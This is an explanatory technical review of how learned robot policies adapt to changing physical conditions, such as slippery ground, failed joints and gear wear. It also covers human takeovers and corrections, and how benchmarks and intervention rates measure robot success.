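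The eight numbers do not have to correspond to particular physical quantities. The robot may not need to know which of two quantities has changed if the same response works for both, as with the mass and friction of a pushed box.

Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with conditions that changed about once a second and sometimes went slightly beyond the training ranges:

| Method | Success rate |
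|---|---|
| Policy given the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization, with no estimate of conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Adjusting z using trial runs in the new conditions | 41.7% |

The adaptation module closed about 80 per cent of the gap between domain randomization and perfect knowledge of z. Even with perfect knowledge, the robot failed in almost a quarter of episodes, so better estimates of z alone would not prevent most of the remaining failures. Without the module, the policy did worse than one trained by domain randomization, probably because it had learned to depend on z. A module that gives bad estimates could therefore be worse than having no module.

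### Oil, sand and mud

The hardest test of grip used an oily plastic sheet, with more plastic wrapped around the A1's feet. The robot crossed it in 90 per cent of runs. In one run that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the robot started to slip after about two seconds and the estimate ẑ changed. The robot then recovered roughly its original stepping rhythm, with slightly higher knee torque. ẑ stayed at its new level while the robot was on the oil.

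The robot walked on sand, mud and dirt without failing. It succeeded in 70 per cent of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail, and in 80 per cent on a pile of cement and a pile of pebbles. It could carry 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the adaptation module, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forwards, a failure that a test counting only falls would have missed.

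Because the estimate uses a half-second history, it lags behind changes in the ground. One tenth of a second after the robot steps onto oil, four-fifths of the history still comes from the old surface. At 0.35 m/s, the robot travels 17.5 cm before the whole history comes from the new surface, so it could cross a narrow patch before the estimate settles. The listed simulation conditions also give all four feet the same friction value, although a robot entering a patch of oil has its front and back feet on different surfaces.

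A camera can provide an earlier warning. *Spectral Signature Mapping from RGB Imagery for Terrain-Aware Navigation* (2025) estimates friction from colour images and passes it to a controller that keeps the planned foot forces inside the friction cone. On a slippery surface, a four-legged robot using these estimates stayed upright, while one using a fixed value fell within 3 seconds. The estimates also kept the robot stable as it walked from rubber onto an oiled patch and back.

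This approach works only if the camera can see the ground and the ground's appearance indicates its friction. A robot could use the camera's estimate to shorten its steps before it reaches a patch that looks slippery, then correct the estimate based on how its feet move.

### Updating a dynamics model from the last few steps

A robot can update a dynamics model and use it to plan, instead of estimating conditions for a policy. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) call their version GrBAL (gradient-based adaptive learner) in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*.

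The model is a neural network with weights θ. At each time step, the robot measures how badly the model predicts the last M steps and changes the weights once in the direction that reduces this error, L:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(last M steps; θ),

where α sets the size of the change. A planner then uses the updated model to compare many possible sequences of commands. The robot carries out the first command of the best sequence, resets the weights to θ and repeats the whole process. In most of the simulated walking and running tests, M was 16 or 32.

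An ordinary neural network usually needs many such updates to learn anything useful. GrBAL uses meta-learning, which means that its training searches for starting weights θ from which one update is enough. It takes a stretch of recorded motion, updates the model on the first part, and measures the updated model's error on the next part. It then adjusts θ to reduce that error.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 1, and predicts that a command u moves the robot forwards by θu, but on a slippery surface the robot moves only half as far. For u = 1 and an error of ½(θ − 0.5)², the gradient is 0.5. With α = 0.8, one update changes the weight from θ = 1 to θ′ = 0.6, so the prediction error falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Once the last M steps all come from firm ground again, the update is zero and θ′ returns to 1. But because every update starts from θ = 1, the error of 0.1 remains even after an hour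 on the slippery surface. GrBAL is designed for quick changes, and a long-lasting change may also need new starting weights.

### A six-legged robot without one of its legs

Nagabandi and colleagues tested GrBAL on a small six-legged robot. One motor drives the three legs on each side, and the robot receives new speed commands 10 times a second. The training data consisted of about 30 minutes each of random movement on carpet, styrofoam and turf.

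GrBAL brought no clear benefit on these familiar surfaces. The robot followed four shapes on each surface, making twelve tests in all. GrBAL had a lower error than an ordinary dynamics model in five tests, a higher error in six and the same error in one.

The researchers then tested the robot in conditions that were not in the training data. They removed a leg, put the robot on a slope, had it pull a load, or introduced an error into the estimate of its position and orientation. The robot followed the intended paths much better with GrBAL than with the ordinary model. With the ordinary model, it drifted to one side when it was missing a leg and slid sideways down the slope.

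The ordinary model still did much worse than GrBAL even when it too was updated during use. This suggests that most of the benefit came from training the starting weights for quick updates.

Unlike the other tests, the one with the wrong pose estimate left the robot's physics unchanged. If the heading estimate is off by 10 degrees, a command to go straight appears to move the robot at a 10-degree angle. The update can make the model predict this apparent motion without identifying the sensor as the cause. As with a displaced camera, an error in the position estimate would still take the robot to the wrong place.

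These tests took place in a room with a motion-capture system, and a separate computer did the calculations. Outdoors, the robot would have to estimate its position with its own sensors, and a slipping foot could corrupt the data the model learns from.

### A joint that loses power

A broken gear may lock a joint in place, while a motor that loses power leaves it free to swing. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) studies sudden power loss in Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Small robots often compensate for a failed joint by taking very quick steps, but a heavy robot has too much inertia and too little spare torque to do this.

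In training, one randomly chosen joint weakens at a random moment in each episode, at first to 25 per cent of its torque. Whenever the robot copes well with a weak joint, the simulator lowers that joint's torque by 1.25 percentage points, so 20 good episodes take it to zero. The policy receives no signal identifying the failed joint. As in Rapid Motor Adaptation, it infers the conditions from recent readings, but here the policy and the part that makes the inference train together.

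Most of the improvement came from giving the policy one earlier reading, taken 0.02 seconds before the current one. Longer histories helped only slightly. A dead joint can probably be detected quickly because it stops following commands, while a slippery floor has no clear effect until a foot pushes hard enough to slide.

The policy also controls how fast the robot steps. After a simulated knee failure, the robot walked on its other three legs. It sped up its stepping rhythm when only one foot was on the ground and slowed it when two were. With a policy that lacked this control, the robot also switched to three legs, but its steps were less regular and its healthy joints moved more jerkily.

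Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle because they usually made the leg useless for walking, while a leg with a failed hip joint could often still help with balance. In simulation, Kyon could climb 10 cm steps with a failed hip joint and handle a 13-degree ramp with a failed knee. The real robot kept walking after a knee lost power, but only on flat ground, because it had no system for measuring the terrain.

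A single policy may not suit every failure. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains separate expert policies for a healthy robot, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg and the loss of both hind legs. In the last case, the robot has to drag its body with movements that would be useless to a healthy robot.

A motor failure is harder to handle when a walking robot carries an arm. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that the arm adds weight, shifts the centre of mass and relies on the body leaning to extend its reach. A gait that keeps the robot upright after a motor failure may therefore still prevent the arm from doing its job.

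### What recent movement cannot reveal

A robot can infer a condition from its recent movements only if the condition affected them. Suppose the robot walks gently, so that each foot needs a horizontal force of at most 0.15 times the force pressing it down. It will move the same way on floors with friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, because its feet don't slip on either. The difference appears only when the robot turns sharply or brakes, and by then it may already be falling.

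Training can make this problem worse. Kumar and colleagues penalised foot slip, which makes the robot safer but gives it less evidence about friction. A robot could deliberately push one foot sideways while the others hold it steady. If the foot slipped, the robot could estimate the friction coefficient with little risk of falling. The test takes time, and the next patch of ground may have different friction.

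The other limit comes from the conditions used in training, which differ between studies:

| | Kumar and colleagues | Gravina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 12 kg | 68 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Motor strength | 90% to 110% | One joint falls from 25% to 0% |
| Change in body load | 0 to +6 kg | −5 to +10 kg |
| History used by the policy | 0.5 seconds | Three readings over 0.04 seconds |

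The smaller robot's policy was trained on very slippery ground but never with a dead motor. The larger robot's policy was trained with dead motors, but the most slippery floor in its training had four times the friction coefficient of the lubricated vinyl in the *SlipSense* tests. Neither training range includes a robot with a failed knee on an icy path. *FT-WBC* similarly describes earlier work on joint failures as covering a predefined range of faults.

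The new conditions don't have to match the training conditions exactly, though. The A1 never encountered sinking ground, vegetation or stairs in simulation, yet it walked on sand and through tall plants. These may have affected its legs similarly to the changes in friction, load and ground height it had practised with. Nagabandi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated arm under outside forces. A model trained without such forces did worst and one trained on the widest range did best, but three models trained on intermediate ranges did about equally well under a force that none of them had encountered.

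### Why a larger change is not always harder

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tests that vary the severity of a change. The simulated walking robots face friction or gravity at 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its original value, body parts of a different size, or "broken" joints, which still have power but a smaller range of movement. A damaged ankle, for example, keeps 80, 50 or 20 per cent of its range.

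The tests measure how well a robot relearns, not whether it can adapt within half a second. In one of the main settings, each method trained for a million steps under the original conditions and 100,000 steps under the new ones. No method did best on every type of change. Training on combined data from both conditions, with no special technique, often worked well.

*Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) reports newer results on some of the same tasks. The table below converts them to ODRL's scale, where 0 is the score of random movement and 100 is an expert policy's reference score.

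| Robot and change | Lowest score among methods | Highest score among methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, half the friction | 89 | 97 |
| Two-legged walker, five times the friction | 6 | 9 |
| Four-legged robot, half the friction | 69 | 93 |
| Four-legged robot, half the gravity | 9 | 44 |
| Four-legged robot, five times the gravity | 25 | 81 |
| Four-legged robot, ankles with half their range | 107 | 120 |
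| Four-legged robot, legs at a fifth of their size | 14 | 23 |

The two-legged walker almost matched the expert at half the friction but hardly improved on random movement at five times the friction. Walking is still possible at high friction, since the expert's raw score was higher there (4,989) than at half the friction (4,229), so the methods failed to find a gait that works. This comparison doesn't show that too much grip is worse than too little, because a fivefold increase is a larger change than a halving.

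The four-legged robot showed the opposite pattern when gravity changed. Scores across all the methods ranged from 9 to 44 at half normal gravity and from 25 to 81 at five times normal gravity, although the second change is much larger. Lyu and colleagues had already noticed that a larger change is not always harder to learn, as almost all their methods did well on a four-legged robot whose ankles had only a fifth of their normal range.

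The ankle and short-leg tasks use the same reference score, so 100 is not the best that each altered robot could achieve, and scores above 100 do not mean that damaged ankles improve walking. Because the reference is shared, the two tasks can be compared directly, and the robot coped far better with stiff ankles than with very short legs. To decide which faults should stop a robot from working, a maintenance engineer would therefore have to test each fault on that robot at several levels of severity.

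## People who disturb, take over and hand back a robot

People can change a robot's conditions in four ways. They can bump the arm or move the object it is reaching for. They can take control, then hand the robot back in a position it did not reach by itself. Engineers may train the next policy on recordings of these corrections, which changes the data it learns from. As people get to know the robot, they also step in earlier, later or less often.

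### When something moves in mid-task

Most tests of mid-task disturbances use simulation, because an experimenter can repeat the same run with and without the disturbance. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 8,000 such pairs of runs, each pair with the same task, starting state and random seed. In the second run, the simulator replays the first run's actions until the gripper comes near a chosen object, then makes one lasting change.

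The eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs each, are moving the target object, moving its destination, shifting the camera, changing the lighting, adding image noise, changing the look of the scene, adding distracting objects and inserting an obstacle. A person in the room could cause most of these.

All 14 policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model (VLA), had the highest success rate after a change, at 66.9 per cent, down from 80.3 per cent. It failed 1,336 of the 6,427 runs it had completed without the change, and completed 264 that it had previously failed. SmolVLA lost the fewest percentage points, but only because it completed just 26.1 per cent of undisturbed runs. The changes turned more than half of those successes into failures.

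Moving the target did the most damage for 11 of the 14 policies. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it matters when a change happens. They shifted the camera either before the robot started or partway through the task:

| Policy | Success with no shift | Camera shifted before the start | Camera shifted in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
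| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

A late shift was less harmful on average than an early one, probably because the robot had already made progress in the familiar view. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded with no shift and with an early one, yet failed when the same shift came mid-task. A test that fixes all conditions before the start would miss these failures.

Commands chosen before a change explain only part of the problem. A policy that issues action chunks may carry out several of these commands before it takes a new image. The average was between 2 and 7.5 commands for the six policies with suitable logs. Zhang and colleagues varied how often four policies took a new image, and at all 18 settings, success stayed 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with the change than without it. After a change, X-VLA even did better with less frequent images, succeeding in 39.2 per cent of runs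 with 16 commands per image and 10.8 per cent with 2.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers 22 static shifts and 20 runtime shifts on eight tasks. Runtime shifts lowered the success rates of 17 policies by an average of 26.5 points. The table below gives success rates for five of the policies under the runtime events that most resemble human interference. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT are VLAs, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, and Anchor-Align is a policy designed for robustness.

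| Event during the task | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Brief takeover without contact | 92.9% | 93.8% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Outdated commands executed | 90.4% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Arm displaced once | 78.3% | 62.9% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Destination moved | 76.9% | 24.3% | 38.2% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
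| Object dropped within reach | 65.3% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Target moved | 50.4% | 5.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Obstacle placed on the route | 21.1% | 16.8% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 9.0% |

Moving the arm did much less harm than moving the target. One likely reason is that a displaced arm can often continue towards the same place, while a moved target requires a new destination. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some policies still reached for the place where the target usually stood in training after it had been moved.

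Obstacles had different effects in the two benchmarks. In *LIBERO-MAX*, an obstacle inserted as the gripper approached an object lowered policies' scores by only 2 to 8 points. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the obstacle blocked the robot's path while it was carrying the object, and at least three-quarters of runs failed. Results from obstacle tests are therefore hard to interpret unless the report says where and when the obstacle appeared.

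Training can fix some of these failures. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 demonstrations with changed conditions and 800 ordinary ones. On tasks outside the fine-tuning data, its success with obstacles rose from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent, averaged over obstacles present from the start and those added later. Success with displaced targets rose from 61.9 to only 68.8 per cent.

Pausing the robot after a runtime event also appeared to help, raising average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies in the table. However, π0.5 succeeded in about 93 per cent of runs after a pause, whatever the event, which is the same as its score with no event. When the target started in an unfamiliar place, the same policy succeeded in only about 73 per cent of runs. Waiting alone would not explain such a full recovery, so the pause may also have removed some of the disturbance.

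Two disturbances in the same run can be much worse than either alone. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9 per cent of runs when the destination moved, 65.3 per cent when the object dropped, and 22.9 per cent when both happened. If the two effects were independent, it would have succeeded in about half of the runs with both disturbances.

Neither benchmark simulates a real push. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* places the arm or object directly in its new position, without simulating the forces of a collision or fall, and leaves mass and friction unchanged. *RoboAda* combines physical changes with changes made mid-task.

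*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes people disturbing real robots by forcing their grippers open and by moving a motherboard during the insertion of a memory card. The robots picked up the dropped parts again and followed the moving slot. These were demonstrations without success counts, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

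### Taking over and handing back

Suppose a policy has queued ten commands, each moving the gripper 5 mm towards a cup. After three, a person takes over and guides the gripper the remaining 35 mm. If the robot then carries out the seven remaining commands, it pushes 35 mm too far. If the commands are fixed positions instead of relative movements, the arm jumps back 30 mm and repeats the end of its old path.

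*HELP* (2026) describes a system for training several robots at once. As soon as someone requests a takeover, the software deletes the queue of old commands. The operator gains control once the virtual-reality controls have synchronised with the robot.

Outdated commands reduced the performance of the five policies in the table by at most 5.4 points, but they are more dangerous when the robot is touching something. If the arm and a surface have a combined stiffness of 10,000 N/m, an outdated command that moves the arm 5 mm into the surface adds 50 N of contact force.

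The start of a takeover can also be abrupt, because the operator's hands are rarely in the same pose as the robot's. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, pauses the policy and smooths the operator's first commands. It also divides each episode into autonomous work, a period in which the operator adapts to the robot, and the recovery. A policy that copied everything the operator did would also copy the clumsy movements from the adaptation period.

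*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) lets a person correct a robot without taking over completely. In its shared mode, the policy keeps working while the person adds small corrections, and the software records the blended commands as training data. Those commands suit the policy that was running at the time. A later policy that copies them may not need the same correction, which should not be applied twice.

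Handing back control also takes care. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model that interprets images and text, rather than a person, takes over from the robot's policy. Before it returns control, the model moves the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, keeps hold of any object in the gripper and repeats the instruction for the current step. It then lets the policy issue a few commands and checks that the task is progressing. In one episode, the policy kept fetching a knife instead of a peeler, even after the model reworded the instruction. The model guided the gripper to the peeler and handed back control, and the policy finished the task.

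If a policy uses recent history, the software should also record the commands that actually reached the motors, or clear the history when the operator hands back control. Otherwise, the history may pair the operator's movements with commands that the robot never carried out, and an adaptation module such as the one in Rapid Motor Adaptation could wrongly register the takeover as a change in the motors.

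The brief takeover in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* lowered scores by at most 8.1 points, but it was an easy case, with small movements that touched nothing. Real operators usually step in because something has already gone wrong. *FailPoint-X* (2026) tests this harder situation. It saves states from one policy's failed runs, trains policies on human recoveries from some of those states, and tests whether the trained policies can finish the task from others. It also measures performance on the ordinary task, which could get worse as a policy gets better at recovering.

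### Learning from corrections

Corrections are valuable because ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 per cent chance of going off course at each step. In a 200-step episode, it spends an average of about 19 steps off course if it never recovers, but only about one if it has learned to recover within five steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's 2011 method, DAgger, supplies the missing examples. The policy runs, an expert gives the right action for the states it reaches, and the policy trains again on both the old and new data. In a later version, HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot and decides when to take over.

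Operators' corrections are a biased sample of the task because they come mostly from moments when the robot was about to fail, and they reflect how a particular operator likes to fix things. The policy also makes different mistakes as it improves, so corrections from the first week may cover problems it no longer has.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, deal with this by weighting the data. Their system, Sirius, sorts recorded steps into demonstrations, human interventions, ordinary robot actions, and the 15 robot actions before each intervention. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, the average time their operator needed to react to a mistake. Sirius then gives each group c the weight

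w(c) = desired share of c / actual share of c.

Interventions get half of the training weight, the actions just before them get none, and demonstrations keep their actual share of the dataset. Ordinary robot actions get the rest. In a dataset with 20 per cent demonstrations, 65 per cent ordinary robot actions, 10 per cent interventions and 5 per cent pre-intervention actions, each intervention step counts five times and each ordinary robot step about 0.46 times.

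Liu and colleagues varied the share given to human corrections in training on two simulated tasks, and one half worked best in both. They suggest that a smaller share wastes the corrections and a larger one leaves too little variety. After three rounds of work and retraining, the policy's success rate with Sirius was 8 per cent higher than with earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots. People also controlled a smaller share of the steps from round to round.

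When storage was limited, discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked best. On one task, a policy trained on the 500 runs that were kept, out of more than 3,000, did at least as well as one trained on all of them. Giving near-failures extra weight therefore seems useful, up to a point.

The two-second window before an intervention is a rough guess at which of the robot's actions were at fault. If an operator hesitates for four seconds after a mistake begins, Sirius treats the first two seconds of the mistake as normal robot behaviour. If the operator steps in early as a precaution, Sirius discards two seconds of good behaviour.

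#### Corrections combined with trial and error

A policy that only copies an operator's corrections tends to copy the operator's slowness too. Luo, Xu and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL, uses reinforcement learning instead, so the policy can find better actions than the operator's. The policy receives a reward when an image classifier detects that the task is complete.

HIL-SERL keeps one store of human demonstrations and another of everything that happens during training. Human corrections go into both, while the policy's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so the policy trains on human actions much more often than their share of the data would suggest.

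The final policies succeeded in every test on every task, including memory-card insertion and furniture assembly. Policies that imitated people succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. The final policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training with a person supervising, though fitting a timing belt took 6 hours.

Some tasks required corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same learning method inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of tests and never assembled a car dashboard. With 20 to 30 demonstrations plus corrections, it always succeeded at both. Flipping an object in a pan needed no corrections.

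Rescues can make this kind of learning overestimate bad actions. Suppose that after tilting a plug badly, the robot could complete the task alone only 20 per cent of the time. If an operator rescues it so reliably that 90 per cent of such runs succeed, the learning algorithm may estimate the chance of success after a bad tilt at 90 per cent. Luo, Xu and colleagues therefore advise against repeatedly using long interventions to complete the task, especially early in training. They found that short, specific corrections worked better.

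The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to a large VLA in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It trained a second network to predict how many steps remain until success, then labeled each robot action as positive or negative, depending on how much the action lowered that prediction. The policy trained on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, to prompt the better kind of action.

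Human corrections automatically get the positive label. This assumes that operators always correct well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't. Taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and corrections do little to improve overall speed. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts refine the details.

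Training on the robots' experience more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions in each round. At the ten-minute limit used in tests, those 360 attempts would take an operator up to 60 hours. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the original level after the second.

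Amin and colleagues used no human corrections when training the robot to fold T-shirts and shorts, and it still completed 50 per cent more items per hour after two rounds. They started each round from the original pretrained model, because continuing from the latest version can let the policy drift over several rounds.

#### Separating the rescue from the mistake

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of misleading rescues with software that records who controls each step. The software also distinguishes a brief correction, after which the policy continues, from a takeover that lasts until the task is done.

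Only demonstrations and takeovers that end in success help set the reference value for a good action. Up to ten robot actions before each intervention get a lower value than the reference action. If the operator marks a state as beyond recovery, the software treats it as a failure even if the episode continues. The policy can then search for better actions, but only among those similar to what people have done.

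After 20 demonstrations, this method reached 90 per cent success without help in 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task. The researchers tested each final policy in 60 episodes without human help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
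| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 95.0% |

HIL-SERL scored lower here than in its original paper, which reported perfect results. The tasks, robot and operators were different, and most of the original training runs lasted longer. The comparison is good evidence that the new method learns quickly in this laboratory, but weaker evidence of how well HIL-SERL would perform with its original settings and more training time.

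An additional experiment shows how an operator's habits can limit a policy's performance. On the cable task, the researchers penalised the policy for departing from an action learned from people, even when its own action was within the permitted range. After about 70 minutes, the policy succeeded in 45 per cent of episodes, compared with 90 per cent without the penalty. The size of the difference is uncertain because each condition had only one training run.

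### How people adapt to the robot

Operators learn how the robot behaves while the policy learns from them. Someone who has seen the robot recover from a crooked grasp may wait to see if it recovers again, while someone who has just watched it break a cup may grab the controls at the first wobble. Liu and colleagues expected the timing of interventions to shift as the policy changed. However, they tested each task with only one operator, and note that the results may reflect that person's skill, experience and tolerance of risk.

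This complicates the most common measure of progress, the intervention rate. HIL-SERL measures it as the fraction of time steps under human control in each episode, averaged over 20 episodes. This rate fell to zero during training, and the corrections also became shorter. Final tests without human help confirmed that the policies had improved.

Without such tests, a falling intervention rate is hard to interpret. Suppose the robot works alone for 48 seconds per task and a new operator needs 12 seconds to fix one mistake, so the intervention rate is 20 per cent of the total time. With practice, the operator fixes the same mistake in 6 seconds, and the rate drops to 11 per cent although the policy has not changed. The rate would also fall if the operator became less attentive.

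One way to separate these effects is to occasionally run an old version of the policy without telling the operator. If the old version also needs less intervention than it used to, the operator has changed. The difference in intervention between the old and new versions on the same day is then a better measure of the policy's progress.

The intervention rate also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a person controls 50 steps of a 100-step episode and none of a 900-step episode. The average of the two episode rates is 25 per cent, but the person controlled only 5 per cent of all steps. Liu and colleagues report the share of all steps in a round, so their figures are not directly comparable with HIL-SERL's.

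### Counting success when people help

Suppose a company reports that its robot succeeded in 95 of 100 runs, but the logs record that someone stepped in during 12 of those successes. The robot completed the other 83 alone. Without help, its success rate would have been between 83 per cent, if all 12 runs would have failed, and 95 per cent, if the operator was overcautious and all 12 would have succeeded anyway. This assumes that no intervention caused any of the five failures.

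Published figures use different ends of this range. In Sirius, the human and robot together completed every task, so Liu and colleagues measured the policy's own success separately. *ReF-HIL* counts an episode as an autonomous success only if nobody intervened, which would give 83 per cent here. HIL-SERL counts rescued runs as successes in its training curves for the HG-DAgger comparison, and warns that the policy's true success rate was probably lower.

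Better records can narrow the range. The most useful are the time of each takeover and hand-back, the operator's reason, and video of the moments before each takeover. If the video shows that in 7 of the 12 rescued runs the robot had already dropped the part out of reach, those runs would have failed without help, and the upper limit falls to 88 per cent. If in 3 others the operator only straightened a part that was already in place, those runs would have succeeded anyway, and the lower limit rises to 86 per cent. Someone other than the operator should make these judgements, ideally without knowing which version of the policy was running.

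In simulation, an experimenter can restore the state at the moment of takeover and let the policy continue. On a real robot, the nearest equivalent is to choose some runs at random in advance and forbid intervention in them except to prevent injury or damage. The operator should record each emergency intervention, and the experimenter should count it as a failure.

Even with perfect records, 100 runs give only a rough estimate of future performance. If 83 runs succeed without help, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 74 to 89 per cent. If 95 do, it is about 89 to 98 per cent. So a company that doesn't know what would have happened in the 12 rescued runs has to allow for a success rate anywhere from 74 to 98 per cent when it decides whether the robot can work unattended.

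## Gear wear, heat and payload under a learned arm policy

An arm can miss its target even when nobody is near it, because its joints no longer respond to commands as they did during training. Many learned policies command only small hand movements, and a separate controller calculates the torque for each joint. When the gears wear or the hand picks up something heavy, the same command can move the hand to a different place.

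Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* using RoboStress, a simulated benchmark that adds joint errors to the LIBERO tasks. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and its predecessor π0, on an arm with seven joints, numbered from J1 at the base to J7 at the wrist.

### Four kinds of joint error

The policy issues a command every 50 ms. The controller recalculates the joint torques every 2 ms, and RoboStress adds its errors at the same rate. Friction and gravity-compensation error change the torque on a joint, while backlash and compliance change its position.

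Friction follows the Stribeck curve, as in a real gearbox. Gravity-compensation error comes from the torque that the controller adds to hold the arm up. The controller calculates this torque from the assumed masses of the arm's parts, so an unknown object in the gripper makes the calculation wrong. RoboStress sets the error to a fraction β of the calculated torque g(q), which depends on the joint angles q:

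torque error = β · g(q).

If a joint needs 30 N·m to hold up the arm and β is 0.4, the torque error is 12 N·m. The joint then settles away from its target unless the controller has integral action.

With backlash, the link (the part of the arm that the joint moves) stays still after the motor reverses until the gear teeth meet on the other side. Compliance is elastic bending of the joint under load. RoboStress treats the joint as a damped spring, so the bending angle η follows

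M·η″ + D·η′ + K·η = −τ,

where τ is the torque on the joint, M its effective inertia, D its damping and K its stiffness. Under a constant load, the joint ends up bent by τ/K. J1 to J4 normally have a stiffness of 6,000 N·m/rad, so a load of 30 N·m bends one of them by 0.005 rad and moves a hand 0.5 m away by 2.5 mm. A worn joint in RoboStress has a fifth of that stiffness, and the hand moves by 12.5 mm.

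In these models, friction depends only on the joint's current speed, and the gravity error depends only on the arm's current pose. Backlash and compliance also depend on earlier motion. A joint that has just taken up a load is still bending, and a joint with backlash can leave the hand in two different places for the same motor angle.

### One reversal with worn gears

Let m(t) be the motor angle, l(t) the link angle and B half the width of the play. At each step, RoboStress applies one of three rules:

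- If m(t) − l(t−1) > B, then l(t) = m(t) − B, because the motor pushes the link forwards.
- If m(t) − l(t−1) < −B, then l(t) = m(t) + B, because the motor pulls the link back.
- Otherwise l(t) = l(t−1), because the teeth are not pushing on each other.

Suppose B is 0.002 rad. The motor turns forwards to 0.100 rad and then reverses:

| Motor angle (rad) | Link angle (rad) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
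| 0.090, going forwards | 0.088 | The link follows 0.002 behind |
| 0.100 | 0.098 | The motor stops and reverses |
| 0.098 | 0.098 | The link stays still |
| 0.096 | 0.098 | The teeth meet on the other side |
| 0.094 | 0.096 | The link moves back |
| 0.090, going back | 0.092 | The link follows 0.002 behind |

The motor turns back by 0.004 rad, or 2B, before the link moves. At a reach of 0.5 m, this is 2 mm of lost motion. When the motor is at 0.090 rad, the hand's position also differs by 2 mm depending on which direction the motor came from.

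RoboStress normally gives J1 to J4 a half-width of 0.00087 rad, which causes less than 1 mm of lost motion at this reach. At the full wear setting, the half-width is 0.013 rad and the lost motion is 13 mm. If the gripper has gone 5 mm past a cup handle and the policy commands it back through such a joint, the hand does not move at first. The controller or the policy has to detect the missing movement and drive the joint further.

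### Success in seven scenarios

At the full setting, RoboStress doubles friction, multiplies backlash by 15, divides stiffness by 5 and quadruples the gravity error to 20–40 per cent, depending on the joint. Its seven scenarios combine these changes. Each success rate below comes from 2,400 episodes.

| Scenario | What gets worse | Where and when | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint errors | Nothing | – | 97.0% | 91.1% |
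| Heavy Payload | Gravity error, compliance | All joints, while holding an object | 44.1% | 42.3% |
| Thermal Drift-Stribeck | Friction | All joints, rising during the episode | 54.1% | 46.1% |
| Thermal Drift-Backlash | Backlash | All joints, rising during the episode | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Aged Transmission | Friction, backlash | All joints, constant | 33.2% | 26.8% |
| Aged Joint-Uniform | Friction, backlash, compliance | All joints, constant | 29.5% | 23.0% |
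| Aged Joint-Shoulder | Friction, backlash, compliance | J1 to J3, constant | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Aged Joint-Elbow | Friction, backlash, compliance | J4, constant | 55.6% | 43.9% |

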